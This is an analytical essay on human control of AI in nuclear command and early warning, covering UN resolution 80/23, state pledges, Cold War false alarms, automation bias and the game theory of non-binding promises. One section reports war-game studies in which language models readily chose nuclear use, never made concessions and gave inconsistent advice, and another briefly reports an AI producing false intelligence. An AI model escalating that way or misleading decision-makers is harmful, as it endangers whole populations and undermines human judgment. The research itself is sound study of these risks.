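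The fifth and sixth give the Assembly's reasons for concern. AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time for a response. The technology can also malfunction, be hacked or produce hallucinations, which are false outputs that a model presents as fact. Biases can affect it too, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Any of these problems could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

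The seventh paragraph quotes the Lima sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations. The eighth quotes the allies' pledge but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom. The ninth acknowledges that AI may bring benefits, such as better ways to verify disarmament.

In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, whether or not the systems use AI. This is wider than Lima, which covers one decision. How much wider depends on which systems count as nuclear command, control and communications. The broad American usage of that term would include warning, but the narrower Chinese usage perhaps would not. The Assembly did not define the systems or "control".

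The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies under which these systems stay under human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The policies should also put the principle into operation, so a one-sentence pledge would not be enough. Governments should voluntarily inform "relevant forums" how they do this, as far as national security allows. If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning here, the paragraph applies only to the five states recognised by that treaty and leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

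In the third paragraph the Assembly stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and leaves existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop them. The fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. The text does not set up inspections or a new body. When Mexico presented the draft, it told the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the text would create no new process and cost nothing.

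### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the First Committee, in which every UN member has a seat. The committee approved Mexico's text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025) list the eight opponents in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. All eight voted no again in the full General Assembly, where the Central African Republic joined them. The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic were the only opponents without nuclear weapons.

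| State | What it has said about human control | What the statement covers | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three-power pledge of 2022, repeated in 2025; Lima, 2024 | Informing and executing the decision | Against |
| United Kingdom | Three-power pledge | Informing and executing the decision | Against |
| France | Three-power pledge | Informing and executing the decision | Against |
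| Russia | Has affirmed it, according to the Arms Control Association | Unclear | Against |
| China | Lima, 2024 | The decision | Abstained |
| India | UN statement, October 2026 | The decision | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No pledge in its reported explanation of vote | – | Abstained |
| Israel | Gave no explanation of vote | – | Against |
| North Korea | Gave no explanation of vote | – | Against |

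### Did the reasons fit the text?

One reason the United States, the United Kingdom and France gave for voting no was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. This is partly fair. The preamble acknowledges benefits for disarmament and risk reduction but does not mention any inside nuclear command itself, such as clearer warning or more time to decide. Switzerland also said the text could have done more to show how AI might lower the risk of nuclear war, and Japan mentioned the need to balance risks and opportunities.

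But Switzerland voted for the resolution and Japan abstained. An unbalanced preamble does not explain why three governments voted against a demand they say they already meet. Their own pledge covers every critical action that informs or executes a nuclear decision, which is nearly as much as the first operative paragraph requires.

The three allies and Russia asked for votes on the draft, and members voted separately on two of its paragraphs, which gives a better idea of what they objected to. The Assembly kept the preamble's list of technical faults in AI by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the decision to return to the subject the following year by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will records no separate vote on the demand for human control. The opponents may not have objected to it, or they may have wanted to avoid being seen to vote against it on its own.

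Voting on a companion resolution, 80/58, which covers military AI in general, suggests that the three allies had different motives. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against this resolution, warning of a path towards a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States appears to have objected to any UN involvement in military AI, while France and the United Kingdom objected only when the subject was nuclear command.

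Britain and France may have objected because the demand came from other countries. When nuclear-armed states make a pledge themselves, they choose the wording, decide what it means and can withdraw it. With a demand from 118 other countries, they would face questions every year about how they carry it out. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly suggest that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This explanation is an inference, but it accounts for the votes better than the complaint about benefits does.

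According to RSIS's summary, Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the matter until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. The resolution does not prevent that discussion, and they could have held it at any time in the previous few years. Dean had proposed the P5 as the forum. Russia's argument concerns timing and does not address the demand for human control.

According to the same summary, China's reasoning was similar to that of the others, but it abstained. Voting no would have been awkward for Beijing because the preamble quotes its commitment with approval. The United States voted no, although the same paragraph quotes it too.

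Of the complaints about the resolution, Pakistan's fits the text best. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out risks beyond nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose about them. The operative paragraphs do leave out AI in missiles and in conventional forces that could attack warning satellites. Egypt, which voted yes, also said the risks extend across the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons. It regretted that Mexico had weakened much of the draft's original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

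Some supporters were uneasy about demanding human control of nuclear weapons because the demand can sound like permission for humans to use them. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the text but explained that it had not done so "as a license for any use or threat of use". States that want nuclear weapons abolished see human control as a temporary measure at most.

### What happened in 2026

Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. These conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so this one produced no agreed text on AI. The 2022 pledge therefore remains a promise by three members of the treaty, and the full membership has not endorsed it.

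In June, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days under the companion resolution. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first meeting under UN auspices on military AI and international security. The meeting was an informal exchange of views, and nuclear command was at most one subject among many.

The First Committee took up disarmament again in October, with AI in nuclear command on its agenda as resolution 80/23 required. India made its statement on human control at this session. The committee also approved Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. No second vote on AI in nuclear command has been publicly reported, but there may have been one, since the committee adopted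 63 texts in 2025 and the press covers only a few of them.

RSIS had expected resolution 80/23 to start a continuing dialogue. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation (ORF), was more cautious and pointed to rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the resolution could achieve. The year's events so far fit the more cautious view. India's statement is the sort of declaration the Assembly had urged, but nothing shows that the resolution prompted it. The statement also falls well short of a published policy that explains how the principle works in practice.

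In early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned against putting AI into command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a short declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of its four points, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

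The declaration does not mention AI, human control, command systems or warning. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces its sentence on nuclear war to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and a joint US-Soviet statement in November 1985. The article also notes that New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February.

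The three leaders set no date for the dialogue and agreed on no arms reductions (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level.

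All three governments published the declaration, in versions that differ mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. Trump and Xi's talks on military AI during the same visit produced no common text.

The declaration does not oblige the states to discuss AI, but the promised dialogue could include it, since a false alarm from a warning system is a nuclear risk. That would also partly meet Russia's 2025 objection, because nuclear-armed states would be talking among themselves, though without the United Kingdom and France.

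### What two states can do alone

Both governments whose conduct the Lima statement concerns agreed to it. Resolution 80/23 has 118 supporters, but none of them has nuclear weapons. This difference matters for a promise with no legal force, because the only states that could act on the Assembly's demand declined to vote for it.

Two governments can also agree to tell each other which tasks in their warning systems they reserve for people, and to keep the answers secret. No nuclear-armed state will give such details to 193 countries. The General Assembly accepted this when it asked for reports only "without prejudice to national security". Wording agreed by two states can also spread to others. The sentence agreed in Lima appeared in a UN resolution a year later, and India used very similar wording in its 2026 statement.

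The Lima understanding has serious gaps, though. It does not include India, Pakistan or Russia, whose missiles are the main threat that American early-warning systems were built to detect. A promise by China or the United States does nothing to slow a hasty decision in Moscow or Islamabad.

The Lima understanding between the United States and China also leaves out strategic warning. It covers human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a separate pledge with two allies, the United States promised human control over the work that informs that decision.

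## Does a human at the moment of decision remove the danger in warning?

A human at the moment of decision removes part of the danger. People caught the best-known false alarms of the Cold War before anyone ordered a launch. They could do so because they had information that did not come from the faulty equipment and a few minutes to use it. A leader who makes the decision with only a machine's conclusion and no time to question it is a much weaker safeguard.

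### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The news agency UPI (2019) attributes this to a launch drill that the system treated as real. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, blames routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, the fault was in the computers, not the satellites or radars.

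US forces reacted before anyone knew whether the attack was real. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war took off without the president. After six minutes, the satellite data still showed no missiles, and the leaders decided against retaliation. Moscow later complained to Washington about the incident.

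The computers reported another attack early on 3 June 1980, and officers held a conference call to assess it. The number of missiles on the displays kept changing without any pattern, and the sensors had detected no launch. Almost the same false data appeared three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from that day, reports that officers settled the matter before it reached a conference call, but some bomber crews had already started their engines. Worn-out computer chips caused some of the false warnings of this period.

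Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Jimmy Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). His assurance rested on the same idea as the recent promises of human control, and it was reasonable for warnings that allowed time to check them.

Another false alarm left much less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a report of a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Brzezinski later gave a more dramatic account, in which he was about to call Carter about a full-scale attack when he learned the alarm was false. Odom's notes from the time raise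 doubts about this account, and Brzezinski may have merged two incidents.

The Soviet case of September 1983 was different because the warning satellites themselves were at fault. The Oko system reported incoming American intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He explained in interviews years later that the system had reported only five missiles, whereas he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launch.

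In all three years, the error came to light while officers were assessing the warning, apparently before the question of nuclear use reached the head of government. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. An understanding that reserves only the final decision for humans, as the Lima sentence does, would therefore allow a government to replace Petrov with a program. It would also not stop bomber crews from starting their engines during the checks, which the other side may notice and misread.

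### How much an alarm should be believed

The right amount of belief in an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks that a sensor detects, and *f* the share of days without an attack on which it gives a false alarm. Then:

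chance that an alarm means an attack = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, or roughly once every three years. These figures are illustrative because governments keep the real ones secret. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a million days would bring about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

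In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a thousand. A million such days would bring 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and raise 999 false alarms. About half the alarms would then be real, although the sensor works as before.

If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. On days when the chance of an attack is one in a million, there would be about one double false alarm for every real attack, so an attack reported by both sensors would be real about 50% of the time. In the crisis, it would be real 99.9% of the time.

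| What the leader has | Chance the attack is real, if one day in a million brings an attack | If one day in a thousand does |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, errors independent | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, one false alarm in ten has a shared cause | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, all errors shared | 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarm, and an officer who rejects nine false alarms in ten but no real ones | 1% | 91% |

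A second alarm adds less information if it relies on the same data or model as the first. Suppose the same program classifies the data from both a satellite and a radar. A fault in that program can make both instruments report an attack that isn't happening. If the two sensors share every error, the second alarm adds no information.

On an ordinary day, if even one false alarm in a hundred has a cause common to both sensors, the chance that two alarms mean an attack falls from 50% to about 8%. Two separate programs can also share errors, for instance if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

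In the table's last row, the officer on watch counts as another sensor. An officer who can see the raw radar tracks, or who knows how a first strike would probably unfold, adds separate evidence. One who sees only a fused estimate of "attack, 97%" has nothing to compare it with and will tend to repeat the machine's error.

People also judge how likely an attack is before any warning arrives, and they can be badly wrong. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983, some senior Soviet officials feared that the West would attack under cover of a NATO exercise. An officer who shared that fear would have had more reason to believe a warning from Oko than an officer who thought an attack almost impossible.

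AI that predicts attacks could influence this starting probability too. If the prediction draws on the same satellite data as the later alarm, a leader who treats the two as separate evidence counts the data twice.

### Do people question a machine's advice?

Automation bias can make a human check of little use. The best recent military evidence on this bias comes from an experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries.

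The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Then they usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials, where they could have checked the answer by eye. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and changed their answers a little over half as often. They changed them in 8.5% of cases when the AI was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The AI's testing record made almost no difference to the civilians.

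Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the contrast, but they do not claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the cadets had less reason to give up their own answers, since they got 77% of the practice identifications right and the civilians got only 52%. AI also became much more familiar between 2022, when the civilians took the test, and 2025, when the cadets did.

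In both groups, it made little difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, which would persist if a human assistant replaced the AI.

The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults, published in 2024. In that study, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too readily, while those who knew a lot were more careful. This supports training to some degree, but a short course could make matters worse if it gives officers confidence without much understanding.

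The bias is probably stronger with a real warning system than in this experiment. The aircraft advice was often wrong, whereas a warning system correctly reports no attack on almost every day of an officer's career. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A warning system's excellent record can therefore make officers less likely to catch its rare failures.

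People can also reject a machine's output when it is correct, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification. A rule telling officers to always distrust the computer would not have saved the airliner.

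### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model might draft the options that a leader sees in a crisis, so its tendencies matter even if a human makes the decision. Researchers have mostly tested these tendencies in war games. Some older games pointed towards escalation, including two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

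*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more elaborate test, run at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that were described in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

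At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a feature of the game that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to step back only 25% of the time.

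GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This matters for warning because missile flight times impose a deadline. A model that seems restrained in tests without a time limit may give different advice when it has to answer before the missiles land. However, Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios because the games with deadlines also had different plots.

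The setting encouraged escalation. The games had winners and losers, the leaders had assigned personalities, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. Payne's study had only 21 games and no human players for comparison. The models also acted as national leaders, and nobody has proposed giving them that role.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied details such as which country had to decide. Eight models each responded to every version five times by recommending an action from a fixed list, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats between 8% and 22% of the time, depending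 on the model.

The length of Payne's games explains some of the difference. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, nearly half of all 15-turn games would include at least one use, which is still far below 95%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the opponents, the prospect of losing and the different models. Neither figure is a forecast of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

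For a human in the loop, the more worrying result from Jensen and colleagues is that the models answered inconsistently. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A president who asked once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

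The models' advice also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% of their choices for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study cannot show whether it amounts to bias. The study also had no human answers for comparison, and its list of options excluded sensible steps such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

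Neither study tested whether a model could tell a real sensor alarm from a false one, or how far a human leader would follow a model's advice. They are therefore better evidence about the options that might reach a leader than about whether AI would have caught the errors of 1979 or 1983. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI argue that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. The experiments make that concern plausible but do not measure the bias.

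### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, including Pakistan, that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The meaning of that promise depends on which of three competing ideas of control is used.

A human in the loop has to approve an action beforehand, whereas a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. Meaningful human control, a more demanding idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, concerns whether the person is able to judge. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report on that debate which lists what states think an operator needs, including enough information about the system and the situation, and the power to limit the system's tasks, change its mission or switch it off.

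The differences become clear if a false alarm reaches a president as an established fact and the president orders a launch.

| Standard | What it requires | Does this launch meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves before the system acts | Yes, the president approved |
| Human on the loop | A person watches and can stop the system | Yes, if somebody could have stopped it in time |
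| Meaningful human control | A person has the information, time and power to judge | No, if the president could not examine the alarm |

Only the third standard, meaningful control, addresses the danger in warning, but it is harder to state and to build into a machine than the first two. For those, a designer can require two keys or an authentication code. There is no agreed measure of how many minutes or how much understanding make control meaningful, so a government could claim to meet the third standard whatever its arrangements.

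Different parts of a warning system may also need different standards. Software that sorts radar tracks handles far too many signals for a person to approve each one, so a human on the loop is the realistic choice. A launch order is a single act, and requiring approval for it adds little burden. The hard cases fall in between, such as when software selects which conflicting signals to leave out of the summary.

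Governments disagree about these terms even for conventional weapons. In its directive on autonomous weapons, the United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than its nuclear pledge. Russia has objected to any discussion of "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not fully studied the technology. His statement concerns current technology and leaves room to change the policy when the technology improves.

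Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object to relying on such labels at all. A program that advises commanders can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out, and the same weapon may switch between human approval and automatic operation. They would instead base oversight on what a system does. For nuclear warning, that would mean asking which information a program can remove, alter or summarise before a person sees it.

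### The case for AI in warning

Better software could make the human's task easier. Horowitz and colleagues expect that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. The arithmetic of false alarms partly supports this view. If AI cut the example sensor's false alarms by 90%, a single alarm would mean a real attack 1% of the time on an ordinary day and 91% of the time in a crisis. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change either figure.

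A designer can always reduce false alarms by making a sensor less sensitive, but the sensor will then miss more attacks. AI is useful if it reduces both kinds of error by separating missiles from clutter more accurately. However, Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike is itself a reason to adopt more AI, and a state with that fear may choose greater sensitivity over fewer false alarms.

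AI could also check the warning system. A program that compared NORAD's displays with the raw sensor data might have flagged the errors of 1979 and 1980 within seconds, because the displays showed missiles that no sensor had detected. The checker would have to be separate from the software it checks to be much use. It could be a simple set of rules, which would be easier to test than a language model.

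The need for more time is greatest in South Asia. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. No leader can weigh evidence properly in that time. Earlier detection or quicker identification would help, although no software can reliably identify a missile's warhead from its flight alone.

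Better warning also has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. A state needs good warning before it can sensibly plan to launch on warning. If AI makes alarms more trustworthy, governments may rely more on that option, which would make the remaining errors more dangerous. Su and colleagues have found no direct link so far between AI and such plans.

### Are humans the greater danger?

Some of the worst risks have little to do with machines. A leader can start a nuclear war deliberately, with accurate information and every human safeguard in place. People can also cause the errors that warning systems pass on, by running a test carelessly or leaving worn-out parts in service. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat automation bias mainly as a problem of human behaviour and training.

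Zimbabwe objected at the UN that a call for human control could seem to license nuclear use. The same objection had come up in 2023, when the United States sought support for a political declaration on military AI. Officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned a sentence on human control of nuclear use, and the United States left it out. The objection has merit, because human control does not ensure that the human will choose well. But it is not a reason to remove the human, and a promise of human control can be worth having even if it deals with only one danger.

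The experiments give no reason to think that current language models would decide better. Payne's models used nuclear weapons readily, and the models Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their recommendation when asked again. A person can be erratic too, but Petrov could draw on knowledge from outside the warning system, such as what a first strike would probably look like, and could act on his doubt.

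His example is weak evidence about what the next officer would do. Payne warns of survivorship bias in the history of nuclear restraint, because we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear war. The same bias applies to false alarms, where the known cases are few and ended safely, and most of the people involved had several minutes and a second source of data.

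## Why would a state keep a promise that has no legal force?

No court can force a nuclear-armed state to honour an agreement, whether it is a treaty or a sentence in a summit statement. A state keeps either kind as long as it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. A promise never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons is fairly easy to keep, because a government that broke it would put itself in danger. A promise about AI in targeting or warning would be harder to keep, since cheating could bring a real advantage and the other side might never notice.

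### Why governments leave the law out

The standard account of informal agreements is the political scientist Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2006). Lipson thinks it misleading to call treaties "binding", because states have to enforce their bargains themselves, whereas a company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, and a court will usually make the partner pay. A treaty's solemn language mainly shows how seriously a government takes its promise, and it makes breaking that promise more politically damaging.

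Governments do not always want to make their promises harder to break. Lipson gives four reasons for choosing an informal agreement: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the terms easy to change, and to reach agreement quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union had no time for a treaty during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so they settled it through an exchange of letters and some secret oral promises. The letters left out the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy because it would have embarrassed Washington.

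His category is wider than non-binding understandings, since it includes executive agreements that lawyers generally treat as binding, but the reasons apply here too. Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima, too little time to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Neither government knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so both had reason to avoid terms that would be hard to revise. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for Lima, because both sides published the result.

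According to Lipson, agreements can be informal because of the rank of the people who make them or because of the form they take. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings both involve presidents, but Lima produced a written sentence, while Shenzhen produced no common text on AI.

Informality also creates a practical problem inside governments. In the early Cold War, West European governments secretly helped the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Unaware of this, the US Congress passed a law to cut off aid to allies that refused to help. A secret understanding about AI in warning systems could fail in a similar way, because the engineers and contractors who build the software would need to know about it.

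An informal agreement may lack more than legal force. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues distinguish three features an agreement can have. Obligation means a rule legally binds the state. Precision means the rule clearly defines what the state must or must not do. Delegation means a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, has authority to interpret or apply the rule. Each can be strong or weak independently of the others.

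The Lima sentence creates no legal obligation, is not very precise and delegates no authority. Its vagueness is separate from its lack of legal force. Two governments could list exactly which tasks they reserve for people and still declare the list non-binding, or they could sign a treaty as vague as the Lima sentence.

### Reputation as a bond

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party gains more at every moment by keeping it than by ending it. Part of that gain is reputation. A government known for keeping its word finds it easier to make other agreements, and it loses that advantage if it cheats. It risks more of its reputation on a treaty than on a non-binding understanding because the promise is more public and more formal.

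Concern for its reputation gives a state more reason to keep some promises than others. Lipson points out that a breach does little harm to a state's reputation if nobody sees it, the terms are ambiguous or the breach looks excusable. All three conditions could apply to AI in nuclear command. The software is secret, "human control" has no agreed definition, and a government could say that an officer was still formally in charge.

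Reputation also matters less as war approaches. A leader who fears an attack within hours will not worry much about being a trusted partner in ten years. Lipson calls it a paradox that states use treaties for their most vital partnerships, such as wartime alliances, even though those treaties are weakest in wartime. The problem is somewhat smaller for AI, because a state can't build an automated command system overnight. But it may be able to switch an existing system from human approval to automatic operation within minutes.

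### When cheating pays

A simple game illustrates the incentives. Two states promise to keep AI out of some nuclear task. In each round, say a year, each state either keeps the promise or secretly cheats. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. The numbers are illustrative.

In a single round, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Repetition changes the incentives, because a state that cheats today risks losing the benefits of restraint in later rounds. Suppose that a payoff next year is worth 90% of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.9), and that restraint ends for good once either state detects cheating.

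Keeping the promise for ever is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Mutual cheating for ever is worth 10. Let *q* be the chance that the victim detects the cheating in any one round. If *V* is the value of cheating persistently, then:

*V* = 5 + 0.9 × [(1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × 10], which gives *V* = (5 + 9*q*) / (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

A cheater who can never be caught gets 50. The value of cheating falls as *q* rises, reaching 30 when *q* is one in nine, so persistent cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection per round is below about 11%. At that rate, a cheater would have a 55% chance of going five years unnoticed, but cheating would still bring no gain because the loss that follows detection is large and permanent.

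The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of detection per round above which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Secret cheating pays 4 | 6% |
| Secret cheating pays 7 | 22% |
| Next year's payoff is worth 99% of this year's | 1% |
| Next year's payoff is worth 70% of this year's | 43% |
| Restraint resumes after two rounds of punishment | 58% |
| Restraint resumes after one round of punishment | Even certain detection is not enough |

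The 70% row resembles a severe crisis, in which the future matters less. The last two rows show a different problem. A threat to abandon restraint permanently deters cheating, but carrying it out also hurts the state that was cheated, which would get 1 a round when it could have had 3, so the cheater may expect that state to relent.

Permanent punishment is also dangerous if detection can be wrong. If both states are honest but each year carries a 2% chance that a mistaken accusation ends restraint, the value of keeping the promise falls from 30 to about 27. Citing work by George Downs and David Rocke, Lipson writes that states often cannot tell whether a rival is cooperating, so they may punish a violation that never happened and start a spiral of retaliation. Shorter punishments limit the damage from such errors but deter less.

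### When cheating endangers the cheater

Now suppose secret cheating yields 2, with everything else as before. This fits automated launch, because a machine that fires on a false alarm could provoke retaliation against its owner. Cheating forever without being caught is now worth 20, less than the 30 from restraint. If a state expects its rival to keep the promise, it will keep it too, even with no chance of detection.

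The promise may still matter because it can change what each state expects of the other. A state that expects its rival to cheat gets 0 by holding back and 1 by cheating, so fear alone could lead both to automate. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 3*p* in a single round and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A public statement that raises each side's confidence above that level can lead both to hold back, even without enforcement.

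The case for restraint may be even stronger for automated launch, because a rival's automatic launcher does not make a state's own launcher any less likely to misfire. If holding back is the better choice even when the rival has automated, a sensible government will hold back without a promise. The main exception is a state that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can order a launch.

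AI can endanger the state that uses it in intelligence work as well as in launch decisions. War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and strategy, reports that in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, an AI produced false intelligence that almost led to war between the United States and China. A government that acts on false intelligence suffers along with its rival, so it has a reason to check the AI's output whether or not it has promised to.

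Other uses of AI offer the owner more and put most of the danger on the rival. A rough classification is:

| Use of AI | What the owner gains | Who bears the danger | Closest version of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without human approval | Little, unless it fears losing its leaders | Owner and rival | Cheating pays 2 |
| Declaring an attack without human checks | A few minutes | Owner and rival, through false alarms | Usually cheating pays 2 |
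| Filtering and combining sensor data | Faster and perhaps better warning | Both, if the owner relies more on launch on warning | In between |
| Drafting strike options | Speed | Both, if the advice is poor or too aggressive | In between |
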